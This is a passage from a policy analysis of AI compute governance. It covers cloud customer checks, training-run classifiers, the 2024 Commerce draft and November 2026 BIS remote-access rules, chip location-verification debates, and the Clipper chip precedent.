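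American military work on chip security also continued. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes GUARD, a project in which a team led by Northrop Grumman is adding security hardware to Nvidia's graphics processors. The hardware would check that the surroundings were safe before letting the processor handle critical information. Petrie's blocks also withhold permission until a check succeeds, but GUARD protects the chip's owner from attackers, while a licensing scheme has to withstand the owner's own attempts to bypass it.

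The government had plenty of money for chips in general. In July, the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent for $874 million of semiconductor research at seven companies, more than 200 times the 2024 funding for FlexHEG. The department said it would support work on optical components, computing architectures, packaging, substrates, materials and memory, but did not list metering or licensing. BIS and NIST, the agencies that would have had to act on the CNAS proposals, are both part of the department that directed this money to other work.

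The strict lost-demand explanation therefore fails for on-chip metering, because governments had shown hardly any demand for it. The Biden administration had money for chip research, but it started no public programme to build a meter. Its officials may have judged the designs too immature to fund. They may also have been busy with export controls, which they could tighten without new hardware.

The same record weakens the design-flaw explanation. A few million dollars is too little to test a chip design fairly, so the absence of a finished product shows mainly that nobody tried to build one. Comparing the parts that had paying customers with the parts that did not is more useful.

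Companies that rent AI chips want to keep their models and data secret from other users and from the cloud provider's staff. Nvidia responded with confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work and produces evidence that the chip is running approved software. A licensing or location scheme would need the same keys and start-up checks. Demand for confidential computing is still growing, and in 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, invited proposals for research on scaling it and making it more secure.

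Almost no customers wanted protection against the chip's owner, and it advanced much less. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Weak demand cannot explain the whole difference, because resisting tampering is also technically harder. But IBM makes tamper-resistant hardware because banks and other customers pay for it. This pattern suggests that engineers could have made considerable progress on licensing and enclosures if somebody had ordered those features.

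Training-run verification is a better case for the design-flaw explanation. Researchers broke the early methods by forging transcripts for small models on ordinary computers, which required neither a chip company's help nor a large grant. More money would probably have produced better methods, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a well-funded developer can't fake a convincing training history for a forbidden model. A government that wanted to require such checks in 2024 would have had no reliable method to specify.

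## Can governments see who is renting large amounts of computing?

No chip on sale can prove how a developer trained a model, so a government that wants to know who is training large models has to ask someone, most obviously cloud providers. Cloud customer checks would require providers to identify their largest customers and, in some cases, tell the government who they are. These checks need no new hardware, so they should have gone ahead if immature technology were the main reason compute governance stalled.

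### How a check would work

Under the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, the provider would count each customer's chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour) and, as Ansari explains, set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. Nobody would investigate a student who rented eight chips for a weekend. The threshold was roughly the computing used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so a customer would reach the threshold after about 14 million chip-hours, equivalent to running 10,000 H100s for 58 days. A warning at half the threshold would give the provider about a month's notice of such a run.

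At $2 per chip-hour, the same customer would owe $28 million, and a company normally knows a fair amount about anyone who owes it that much. The check would formalize this knowledge by having the provider record the customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), key staff and stated purpose. The provider would report the customer to the government only if these details matched a high-risk profile.

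The provider can see quite a lot without opening customers' files. Ansari lists the type and number of chips, the hours used, how the chips are wired together, the network traffic and the power draw. The wiring is especially informative, because eight thousand chips could be training one large model if they are joined by very fast links, but probably aren't if they are scattered across a building and barely communicating. Customers can still hide their code and data by encrypting their work.

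Power is the crudest of these signals. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. That is 0.15 per cent of the load in a 100-megawatt data centre, too little to notice on the building's meter. A run on 10,000 H100s is much easier to spot, since the chips alone can draw 7 megawatts, but a climate simulation or a financial model can also draw steady power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often analysts using power readings mistake other work for AI training.

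### Can software recognise a training run?

A provider can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer is doing. Some researchers therefore want providers to run a classifier, a program that learns from past examples to sort computing jobs by type. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used signals from the whole cluster, such as power and network traffic, and from individual machines, such as how busy the processor cores were and how fast data moved in and out of memory.

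The result comes from datasets such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a public collection of logs from a research computing system whose users had no reason to disguise their jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised jobs, which a customer hiding a forbidden training run would have a strong reason to submit. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. Ansari therefore rates the method as ready for use where customers cooperate, but as needing more engineering where they might not.

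Even with honest customers, a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time can be wrong about half the jobs it flags as AI training. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs in a year, 500 of them AI training, and the classifier is 95 per cent accurate on both kinds. It correctly flags 475 of the training jobs, but it also flags 475 of the other 9,500. On a cloud that mostly serves AI companies, a smaller share of the flags would be wrong, but the provider would also need to tell training from running a finished model for users, and a run that broke the rules from one that did not.

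A customer who disguises a training run by padding it with useless work must pay for that work. Padding of 20 per cent would add $5.6 million to the $28 million bill above, which might deter a start-up but hardly a government. A related signal, which Ansari takes from a RAND analysis, is the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, since AI consists largely of that operation. Measuring this share would mean monitoring customers' chips more closely than billing requires, and some customers would object.

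A classifier is therefore most useful for deciding which customers to question. If a company described as an animation studio appears to be training a language model on 5,000 chips, the provider can ask why, and the studio may have a good explanation.

### Ways around the check

The simplest way to stay below a threshold is to split work among providers. A developer could save its half-trained model and continue training it on another cloud. If it used four providers in turn, each would see 3.5 million of the 14 million chip-hours, a quarter of the threshold. Using them in turn avoids the slow connections that make it hard to train one model at several sites at once. The remedy is for providers to report large customers well before they reach the threshold, so that a government office can add up the totals. That office would then hold commercially sensitive information about most of the AI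 industry, including many companies that had done nothing wrong.

Adding up the totals works only if the office knows that four customers are really one developer. A developer can rent through companies with different names, directors and addresses, and a provider that checks only their registration papers will find nothing wrong. Banks have had the same trouble with shell companies for decades, despite having much larger compliance departments.

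A customer turned away by American providers can also try a provider in a country without such rules. A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to check it. Many of the largest AI companies own or control some of their computing, so customer checks would need to be combined with a duty on owners to report large clusters, like the duty that lapsed with Executive Order 14110.

These gaps limit what customer checks can achieve, but they are a weaker argument for having no checks at all. Most customers have no reason to set up four shell companies, and those that set them up have to spend money and involve more people who might reveal the arrangement.

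### The 2024 proposal

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The rule appeared under Biden but began with an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Trump's order was a response to foreign hackers, who were renting servers in the United States, using them to attack American targets and moving on before investigators could identify them. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose identity checks, but Commerce took three years. In that time, Executive Order 14110 told it to also make cloud companies report foreigners who used their servers to train powerful AI models.

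Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. It would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, along with the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also have had to identify the customer's beneficial owners, make foreign resellers of its services do the same, and certify its compliance to Commerce every year. Commerce could have exempted providers with good programmes for preventing abuse, and could have ordered providers to restrict accounts from particular countries or people.

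The AI part was narrower. A provider would have had to tell Commerce when it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce would have published the technical definition of such a model separately and updated it as the technology changed.

The draft's main weakness was that it combined two problems of very different sizes. A hacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon, so the identity checks had no minimum size and applied even to free trials. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and only a few customers in the world can pay for them. An AI regulator would have gained little from the great majority of the checks. If a provider had two million accounts and each check cost $3, it would spend $6 million to find perhaps a few dozen customers who could train a large model.

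Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that the draft covered too many services, that collecting so much personal data could conflict with foreign privacy laws, and that foreign customers would move to non-American rivals who asked fewer questions. They also pointed out that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking the American ones too. The industry had an obvious interest in avoiding the expense, but most of these points were fair, and the one about rivals was serious because the draft bound only American companies and their resellers. Limiting the rule to rentals above a minimum size would have answered most of the complaints about AI, but it would not have helped against hackers, who were the reason for the original order.

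Comments on the draft rule closed on 29 April 2024. The Biden administration did not finish the rule in the nearly nine months it had left, compared with the 101 days it had for the reporting rule that BIS proposed that September. The rule was still a draft in January 2026. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction on AI training but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place.

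Neither explanation fully fits this history. The measure was badly late long before 2025, and its legal basis survived the change of government, so the loss of support that year cannot be the main reason it stalled. The draft's breadth is a design flaw, but officials could have fixed it quickly by limiting the AI provisions to large customers. They did not try to in nine months, which suggests that the AI part never had much political support of its own.

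### Renting as a gap in export controls

The 2024 draft would have gathered information, but it would not by itself have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips that it could not legally buy. For years, BIS held that its export rules did not stop this either. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export rules, and repeated this in 2014. The rules applied to the chip itself, so if it stayed in a Malaysian data centre and only the results of its calculations went to Shanghai, nothing had been exported.

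That position was reasonable in 2009, when little of the computing available to rent had much military value. By 2024 it meant that a company barred from buying 10,000 H100s could rent them instead. Members of Congress responded with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the government's export control powers to the use of a controlled item over a network. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed a second in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would give BIS the power to restrict remote access without setting a threshold or specifying which customers to restrict, so even if enacted it would leave those difficult choices to a later rule.

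BIS meanwhile began to put customer checks into individual export licences. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) required H200 buyers to screen their remote users. The requirement applied only to buyers who needed a licence, so it did not cover data centres elsewhere whose owners had bought their chips without one.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed those data centres in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the controls on shipping chips. The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which was also an interim final rule. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions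 on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS issued the new rule without first publishing a draft, relying on the 2018 Export Control Reform Act.

The rule regulates the export of a chip according to what the data centre will do with it, and does not treat renting out the chip as an export. Controls of this kind are older and do not depend on the powers in the Remote Access Security Act. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company with its headquarters in China, Macau or another of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary is covered. Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and a seller can't avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking.

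The licence requirement continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips to serve a European bank and starts renting them to a Chinese AI company two years later, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

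"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre could provide up to 757 of them without a licence. For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 333 chips, or fewer than five of the company's 72-chip racks.

That is small for frontier training. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. But they are enough to train some useful models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A cluster of that size has a TPP of about 32 million and would need a licence, but 757 H100s could do the same training in about five months without one. V3 was close to the frontier at the end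 of 2024 and is far behind it now, so BIS has set its licensing threshold at a sensible level for slowing the most advanced work. Better algorithms will let developers do more below that threshold each year, so BIS will have to lower it to keep the same effect.

### Linked data centres and the 90-day deadline

BIS counts "linked data centres" together to stop operators from staying under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster says sites are linked if their networks let them pool computing, share work and copy each other's data as if they were one facility. If three linked sites each rented 300 H100s to a Chinese customer, they would together provide about 14.2 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence even though no single site came near the limit.

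It is less clear how closely sites must be linked to count as one. Almost every data centre is connected to others in some way, and large cloud providers routinely copy data between sites in case one fails. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would treat them as one, and whether to keep the computing for Chinese customers separate. It also says the industry should comment on the threshold and the method of adding sites together, which it can do until 19 January 2027.

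Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's start, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS, which is short of staff, is slow to issue the licence. BIS cannot easily take back chips that are already running in Johor, but it can refuse to let the operator buy more. That is a serious penalty for a company whose chips will be out of date in a few years, but a minor one for a company that plans to make its money quickly and close.

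Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Operators have a good argument for contesting them, because BIS had twice said publicly that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, and companies built data centres on that understanding. Changing the policy is different from suggesting that people who followed the old one may have been breaking the law.

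The rule also adds a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local operators in all five countries, which those operators may well resent.

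### The effect on Malaysia

Among the countries with available figures, Malaysia has the most to lose from the rule. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective, and that projects depending heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. An unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data centre project said up to half of the future capacity operators had signed for in south-east Asia "may not happen".

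That last figure is uncertain because it comes from one anonymous person, about a week after the rule took effect. The same source said that operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand, sometimes expecting to pay a penalty for not using it, so part of the lost capacity might never have existed. Some loss is still believable, because a rule that aims to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia will reduce the rent that Malaysian data centres collect. Most of the cost falls on people who had no say in the rule.

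The Malaysian government has not resisted. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, saying operators should comply. BIS had warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or harsher chip rules, so the government may be acting more out of prudence than agreement.

### Customers behind customers

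On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six related firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they would help divert advanced chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of these companies, Speedmatrix of Malaysia, operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group.

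If that report is right, an operator who checked only the tenant's identity would have found no link to China, because the tenant was a Malaysian company registered in Malaysia. The November rule covers indirect as well as direct access and requires "robust due diligence" on ownership and control, so an operator must ask who its customer's customers are. Some customers will lie, and the operator has no power to search their offices.

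Checking is easy once the government has published a firm's name. Malaysia's investment ministry arranged for data centres to be told not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted firms, Mustaffa reports. But a blacklist works only after somebody has identified the intermediary, whose owners can set up another company while investigators are still documenting the last one.

### What the rule solved and what it avoided

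| | Draft of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Chip exporters and data centres abroad that use covered chips |
| Which customers matter | All foreign customers | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Minimum size | None for identity checks | 12 million TPP |
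| Does the customer's purpose matter? | Yes, for reports on AI training | Only for the recommender exemption |
| What the provider must do | Keep records and report some training | Obtain a licence |
| Chips inside the United States | Covered | Apparently not covered |

The minimum size removes the worst feature of the 2024 draft. A data centre that rents out a few dozen chips is exempt, and the expense falls on companies with large contracts and legal staff. The new rule also deals better with foreign providers. The draft applied only to American providers, so a customer could avoid it by using a foreign one. The November rule applies to any owner of controlled chips, so a customer can avoid it only by finding a data centre that uses other chips.

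BIS mostly avoided the hardest question, which is what a customer is doing with the chips. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing it can use, regardless of whether the company is training a model, how many operations the training has taken or what the model might do. This makes the rule much easier to apply, because corporate ownership, even with shell companies, is easier to establish than the contents of an encrypted training run. But it also makes the rule a poor substitute for Egan and Heim's goal of detecting the development of a dangerous model, whoever is behind it.

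The customer's purpose still matters because BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It excluded them because they do not pose the same threat, but the same chips can also train large language models, and some companies, such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, build both. If ByteDance rents 5,000 chips for recommendations, the data centre has to trust its description of the work or find some way to check it. A classifier would be useful here, but researchers have not tested classifiers against customers with a motive to hide their purpose, which this customer would have.

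Developers can also still split their rentals to stay under the threshold. Linked sites count together, but the definition does not appear to combine data centres that belong to unrelated operators and share no systems. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of four such companies and have 2,800 in total, more than DeepSeek used for V3. Training one model across all four would be slow and awkward, but the developer could easily run four separate experiments or serve a finished model to users. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule showed America was serious about closing loopholes. "Narrowing" would be more accurate, given the threshold, the exemption and the licences that BIS may still grant.

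Very little in the new rule depended on technology from 2026. BIS had measured chips in TPP and restricted sales by the location of a company's headquarters since October 2023, and data centres could count the chips they rented out long before that. Officials could have written something close to the November rule in 2024, with the same gaps. The obstacles were legal and political, because they would have had to abandon the 2009 opinion and anger data-centre owners in friendly countries. The breadth of the 2024 draft counts as a design flaw, but the absence of a narrower rule for almost three years is better evidence of weak demand.

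The rule also gives the US government no new information about most renters of computing. Because it controls exports, it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, although the 2024 draft would have. It also doesn't require anyone to report what an American, British or Emirati developer is training, even if the developer rents 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the threshold.

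## What would hardware mechanisms cost sellers, buyers and security?

A hardware mechanism could work as intended and still do more harm than good. Hackers could attack it, foreign buyers could distrust it, and honest customers would have to do extra paperwork. If these harms are large, they support the design-flaw explanation. But most of the companies that describe the harms would also suffer them, which makes their evidence hard to judge.

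### Nvidia's case against backdoors

In its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that building a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) or a kill switch (a way to disable it remotely) into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who discovered it could use it. The company says good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one failure does not bring down the whole system, whereas a kill switch is a single point of failure. It also recalls that governments and companies hurried to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, and considers it odd for a government to order a new one.

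The risk that an attacker could trigger them is a good argument against remote off-switches. If an attacker disabled 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, their owner would lose $4.8 million a day, and the customers might lose more.

Offline licensing has a milder version of the same weakness, because chips stop if their licences expire while the licensing authority cannot issue new ones. If licences last thirty days and chips renew on different days, a two-day outage would stop about 7 per cent of them, whereas with one-day licences it would stop them all. Longer licences are safer for honest owners, but they also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

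The post's examples of medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars are less convincing, because the proposals were mostly about chips in data centres. CSIS notes that the draft Chip Security Act, the bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, explicitly excludes consumer hardware and "edge" devices, which run AI outside data centres.

The argument is also much weaker against location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds that software for timing a chip's replies could not slow the chip, switch it off or read its data. An attacker who took over a well-designed location service could learn roughly where some chips were, or make them appear to be somewhere else, but could not use it to shut down a data centre.

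Badly designed software could do more damage. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would create vulnerabilities that could compromise the systems using the chips. Muffett, in *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, warns of supply-chain attacks, in which hackers reach their victims through a trusted supplier. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-monitoring software, and thousands of organisations installed it. Muffett also mentions Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone companies and reportedly reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. This is the best real example of attackers exploiting a system that companies built for the government.

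The Action Fund answers that location checks would use secure channels already present in Nvidia's chips, so they would add no hardware vulnerabilities. That is right about hardware, but any new program can have bugs, and one that ran on every exported AI server would be an attractive target. Nvidia evidently considers this risk acceptable, since it already offers customers its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the software is also open source, so outsiders can look for flaws.

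In its post, Nvidia says that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Action Fund quotes this in support of location checks, but a legal requirement would not be optional. An owner might still be able to turn the software off, and a regulator would then have to treat a chip that stopped reporting as suspicious. That would be a reasonable compromise, because the owner would keep control of the machine and the regulator would still learn where to send an inspector.

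### What Chinese regulators asked about the H20

China's reaction to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, was an early sign of how foreign governments would react to chip tracking. On 21 July 2025 China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors that let manufacturers switch on cameras or collect data. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and required it to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and hand over supporting documents, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

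The regulator said it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

The statement offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, and no American law required one. The Chip Security Act had been introduced eleven weeks earlier and had not passed either chamber. So location verification began to hurt Nvidia before anyone had adopted it. Fortune (2025) also reported that Chinese officials' doubts followed American discussion of backdoors and kill switches.

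The fines available under Chinese cybersecurity law, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), were trivial for Nvidia. The greater danger was a formal security review. China opened one into the American memory chip maker Micron in March 2023 and announced seven weeks later that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying from Micron, and other Chinese companies became wary of it.

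The complaint also suited Beijing. The Decoder reports that reducing reliance on Nvidia had been a priority for China since the first American chip sanctions in 2022, long before the tracking bill. A security scare gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025), a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, soon tied the H20 allegations to the bill.

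Chinese officials' fear of American chips that report their location may be sincere, even if it is also convenient. The United States has kept Huawei equipment out of its telephone networks because of what the Chinese government might do with it, and American officials would be unlikely to accept Chinese chips that reported their location to China.

### Does checking location lead to switching chips off?

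Proponents answer that knowing where a chip is differs from being able to disable it. They are right about the technology, and the bill partly supports them. The Action Fund says the bill forbids kill switches, and quotes a clause under which it "may not be construed as requiring" a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. But that clause does not forbid such features. CSIS describes firmer language in the draft, including a ban on features that could disable a chip without due process. It adds that the bill leaves more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

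A foreign buyer has to consider what Congress might require next, as well as what this bill says. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters about a plan under which regulators would track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill that followed dropped the second part, but Foster still wants it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and somebody would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.

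Buyers in friendly countries matter most here because they own most of the exported chips that a location check would track. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, argues on their behalf that a tracking mandate would make Washington appear to control American AI products. Some allied governments are already replacing American software. When Flynn wrote, shortly before a House committee voted on the bill in March 2026, the bill also raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what customers were doing with their chips.

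Flynn also concedes that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify location, and that allies' current worries about American technology are unfounded. Unfounded worries can still cost a company sales, but the government could reduce those worries by publishing the software's code and letting foreign experts test it. If the worries were accurate, only removing the feature would help.

On privacy, the Action Fund points out that data-centre operators already monitor the temperature and power use of every chip, which reveals more about their work than a location accurate to about 50 miles. Chip companies would hold the location data and notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers most of the concern about commercial secrets, but it is less reassuring to foreign ministries, which know that American courts and agencies can order American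 companies to hand over their records. TechNet, another trade association, similarly objects that the bill could affect data sovereignty, a country's control over data within its borders. An operator outside the United States that released only a yes-or-no answer for each chip would meet this objection better than a promise to limit disclosure.

### How many sales would tracking cost?

Nvidia's Chinese business has shrunk sharply, but the figures do not show how much of the loss came from fear of tracking. China supplied about nine per cent of the company's revenue in its 2026 financial year, according to The Next Web (2026). Huang told investors that Nvidia's forecasts "assume zero for China", Quartz reported. By 24 February 2026, two months after Trump allowed sales of the faster H200, Nvidia had not sold one in China, according to a Commerce Department official cited in Bloomberg Government's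 *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

American export controls had reduced these sales since 2022, and Beijing was steering buyers to domestic suppliers. Fear of tracking added to these pressures, but Nvidia would probably still have lost most of this business even if every Chinese official had believed its denial.

Tracking would prevent some sales that the United States wants to stop. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Chip companies earned revenue from the first sale of those chips. In June 2026, senators cited a higher figure in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Culper Research alleged that China still drove more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, partly through illegal diversion and intermediaries in south-east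 Asia. Culper is a short-seller and profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so its estimate deserves caution.

Nvidia would lose sales to smugglers, but ending those sales is the purpose of the policy, so the loss should not count against it. In 2025 the loss might have been very small, because demand was so strong that Nvidia could have sold the same chips to other buyers.

The more serious worry is that honest buyers will choose another supplier. Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". This would appeal to some governments, although a country that bought from Huawei to escape American influence would have to consider Chinese influence. The Action Fund replies that China cannot currently make enough chips to meet world demand. That makes a rapid loss of customers unlikely, but the risk is greater over ten years, because buyers who resent American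 controls now may switch once they have a real alternative.

Proponents also argue that verification would increase exports. If officials cannot tell whether chips have stayed in Malaysia, they can restrict sales there or accept some smuggling. With a reliable location check, they can approve more sales and investigate the chips that move. The Diffusion Rule similarly offered validated users more chips in return for tighter security.

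Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 that better verification would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. But all six sell tracking technology and would gain from a law requiring it.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia, is a less partial source. He told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He is only one reseller, and his answer depends on BIS approving more sales in return. The Chip Security Act's opening section says American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI industry (U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025)), but this is a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion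 that does not oblige BIS to grant any licences.

### The burden on honest customers

The clearest official figures on compliance come from the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees at $240,000 a year each, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is a small expense for an agency that polices trade in chips worth $50,000 each. The new staff would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

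The budget office also estimates that the bill's requirements on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such a requirement as expensive. This figure leaves out the most important expense, the location checks themselves. The checks would be among the conditions of an export licence, and the budget office does not count those conditions as a government mandate because nobody has a right to a licence. The figure covers only a duty on some companies without licences to answer BIS's questions, which costs little. The estimate therefore cannot show that tracking would be cheap for industry, though CSET's study and the older IAPS estimate both suggest that it would be affordable.

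Smaller customers would probably pay more per chip. If an inspection costs $10,000, that is $2 per chip at a site with 5,000 chips, but $200 per chip at a site with 50. Even $200 is only 0.4 per cent of the price of a $50,000 chip, so the cost would rarely bankrupt a customer. The bill lets companies choose among audits, certifications and other methods, which helps data centres without an outside connection.

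False alarms and delays would be harder on honest owners. Someone would have to account for every chip the pings wrongly flagged, and BIS might hold up new orders in the meantime. A data centre that received 1,000 chips one month late would lose about $1.4 million in rental income at $2 per chip-hour.

Rudometkin's honest customers in Malaysia already face such delays because of the licence requirement that BIS imposed in November 2026, which involves no hardware mechanism. He told Martin that these customers had passed background checks and now have to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also worries about "vilifying an entire region". Governments that lack information about individual chips tend to restrict whole countries, which also burdens honest customers. A fair estimate of the cost of location checks would subtract the paperwork those checks could replace.

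### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's blog post compares on-chip controls to the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal permission. Each chip contained a secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip encrypted that call's key with its own secret key and sent the result in a block of data. Police could obtain both halves of the chip's key from the agencies, use them to recover the call's key, and decrypt the call.

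A receiving chip would accept a call only if the block carried a valid checksum, a short code meant to show that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could defeat this check by trying random blocks until one passed. The checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so at 0.038 seconds per attempt this took about 42 minutes on average. The user would then have Clipper's strong encryption without giving the police a way to read the call.

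Nvidia says in its post that Clipper's flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, and that the stored keys created a central target. The second point is fair, because a thief with both halves of the keys could have listened to calls. But Blaze's attack let users escape the government's control rather than exposing them to hackers. It is a better precedent for how a smuggler might defeat an on-chip licence than for how a criminal might break into a hospital.

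Clipper also shows how to separate a technical flaw from political opposition. Privacy groups, cryptographers and companies were already attacking the project in 1993, a year before Blaze published the flaw, so the flaw cannot have caused their opposition. Fixing it would not have won them over either. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the attack from 42 minutes to about five years on a single chip, but this would have made government access harder to bypass, and opponents objected to that access.

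Clipper's supporters still held power, and the government adopted the chip as a federal standard in February 1994, so lost demand among officials is a poor explanation for its failure. Few private customers wanted the chip because its purpose put them off, and better engineering could not have fixed that. A chip that the US government can disable has the same problem with foreign buyers.

The Action Fund argues that location verification differs from Clipper because it could arrive in a software update, it would not read customers' data, and private companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper used a secret algorithm. These differences make Clipper a poor comparison for location checks. It is a much better comparison for on-chip licensing and off-switches, which would put secret keys and a government-imposed control inside the hardware.

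Buyers also had more choice in the 1990s. Clipper was voluntary for private companies, which could use other encryption, some of it free. An exporter could not opt out of the Chip Security Act, and a data centre that wants the fastest AI chips has few other suppliers. A chip mandate could therefore survive even if it were as unpopular as Clipper, at least until competitors catch up.

### When an objection is both true and convenient

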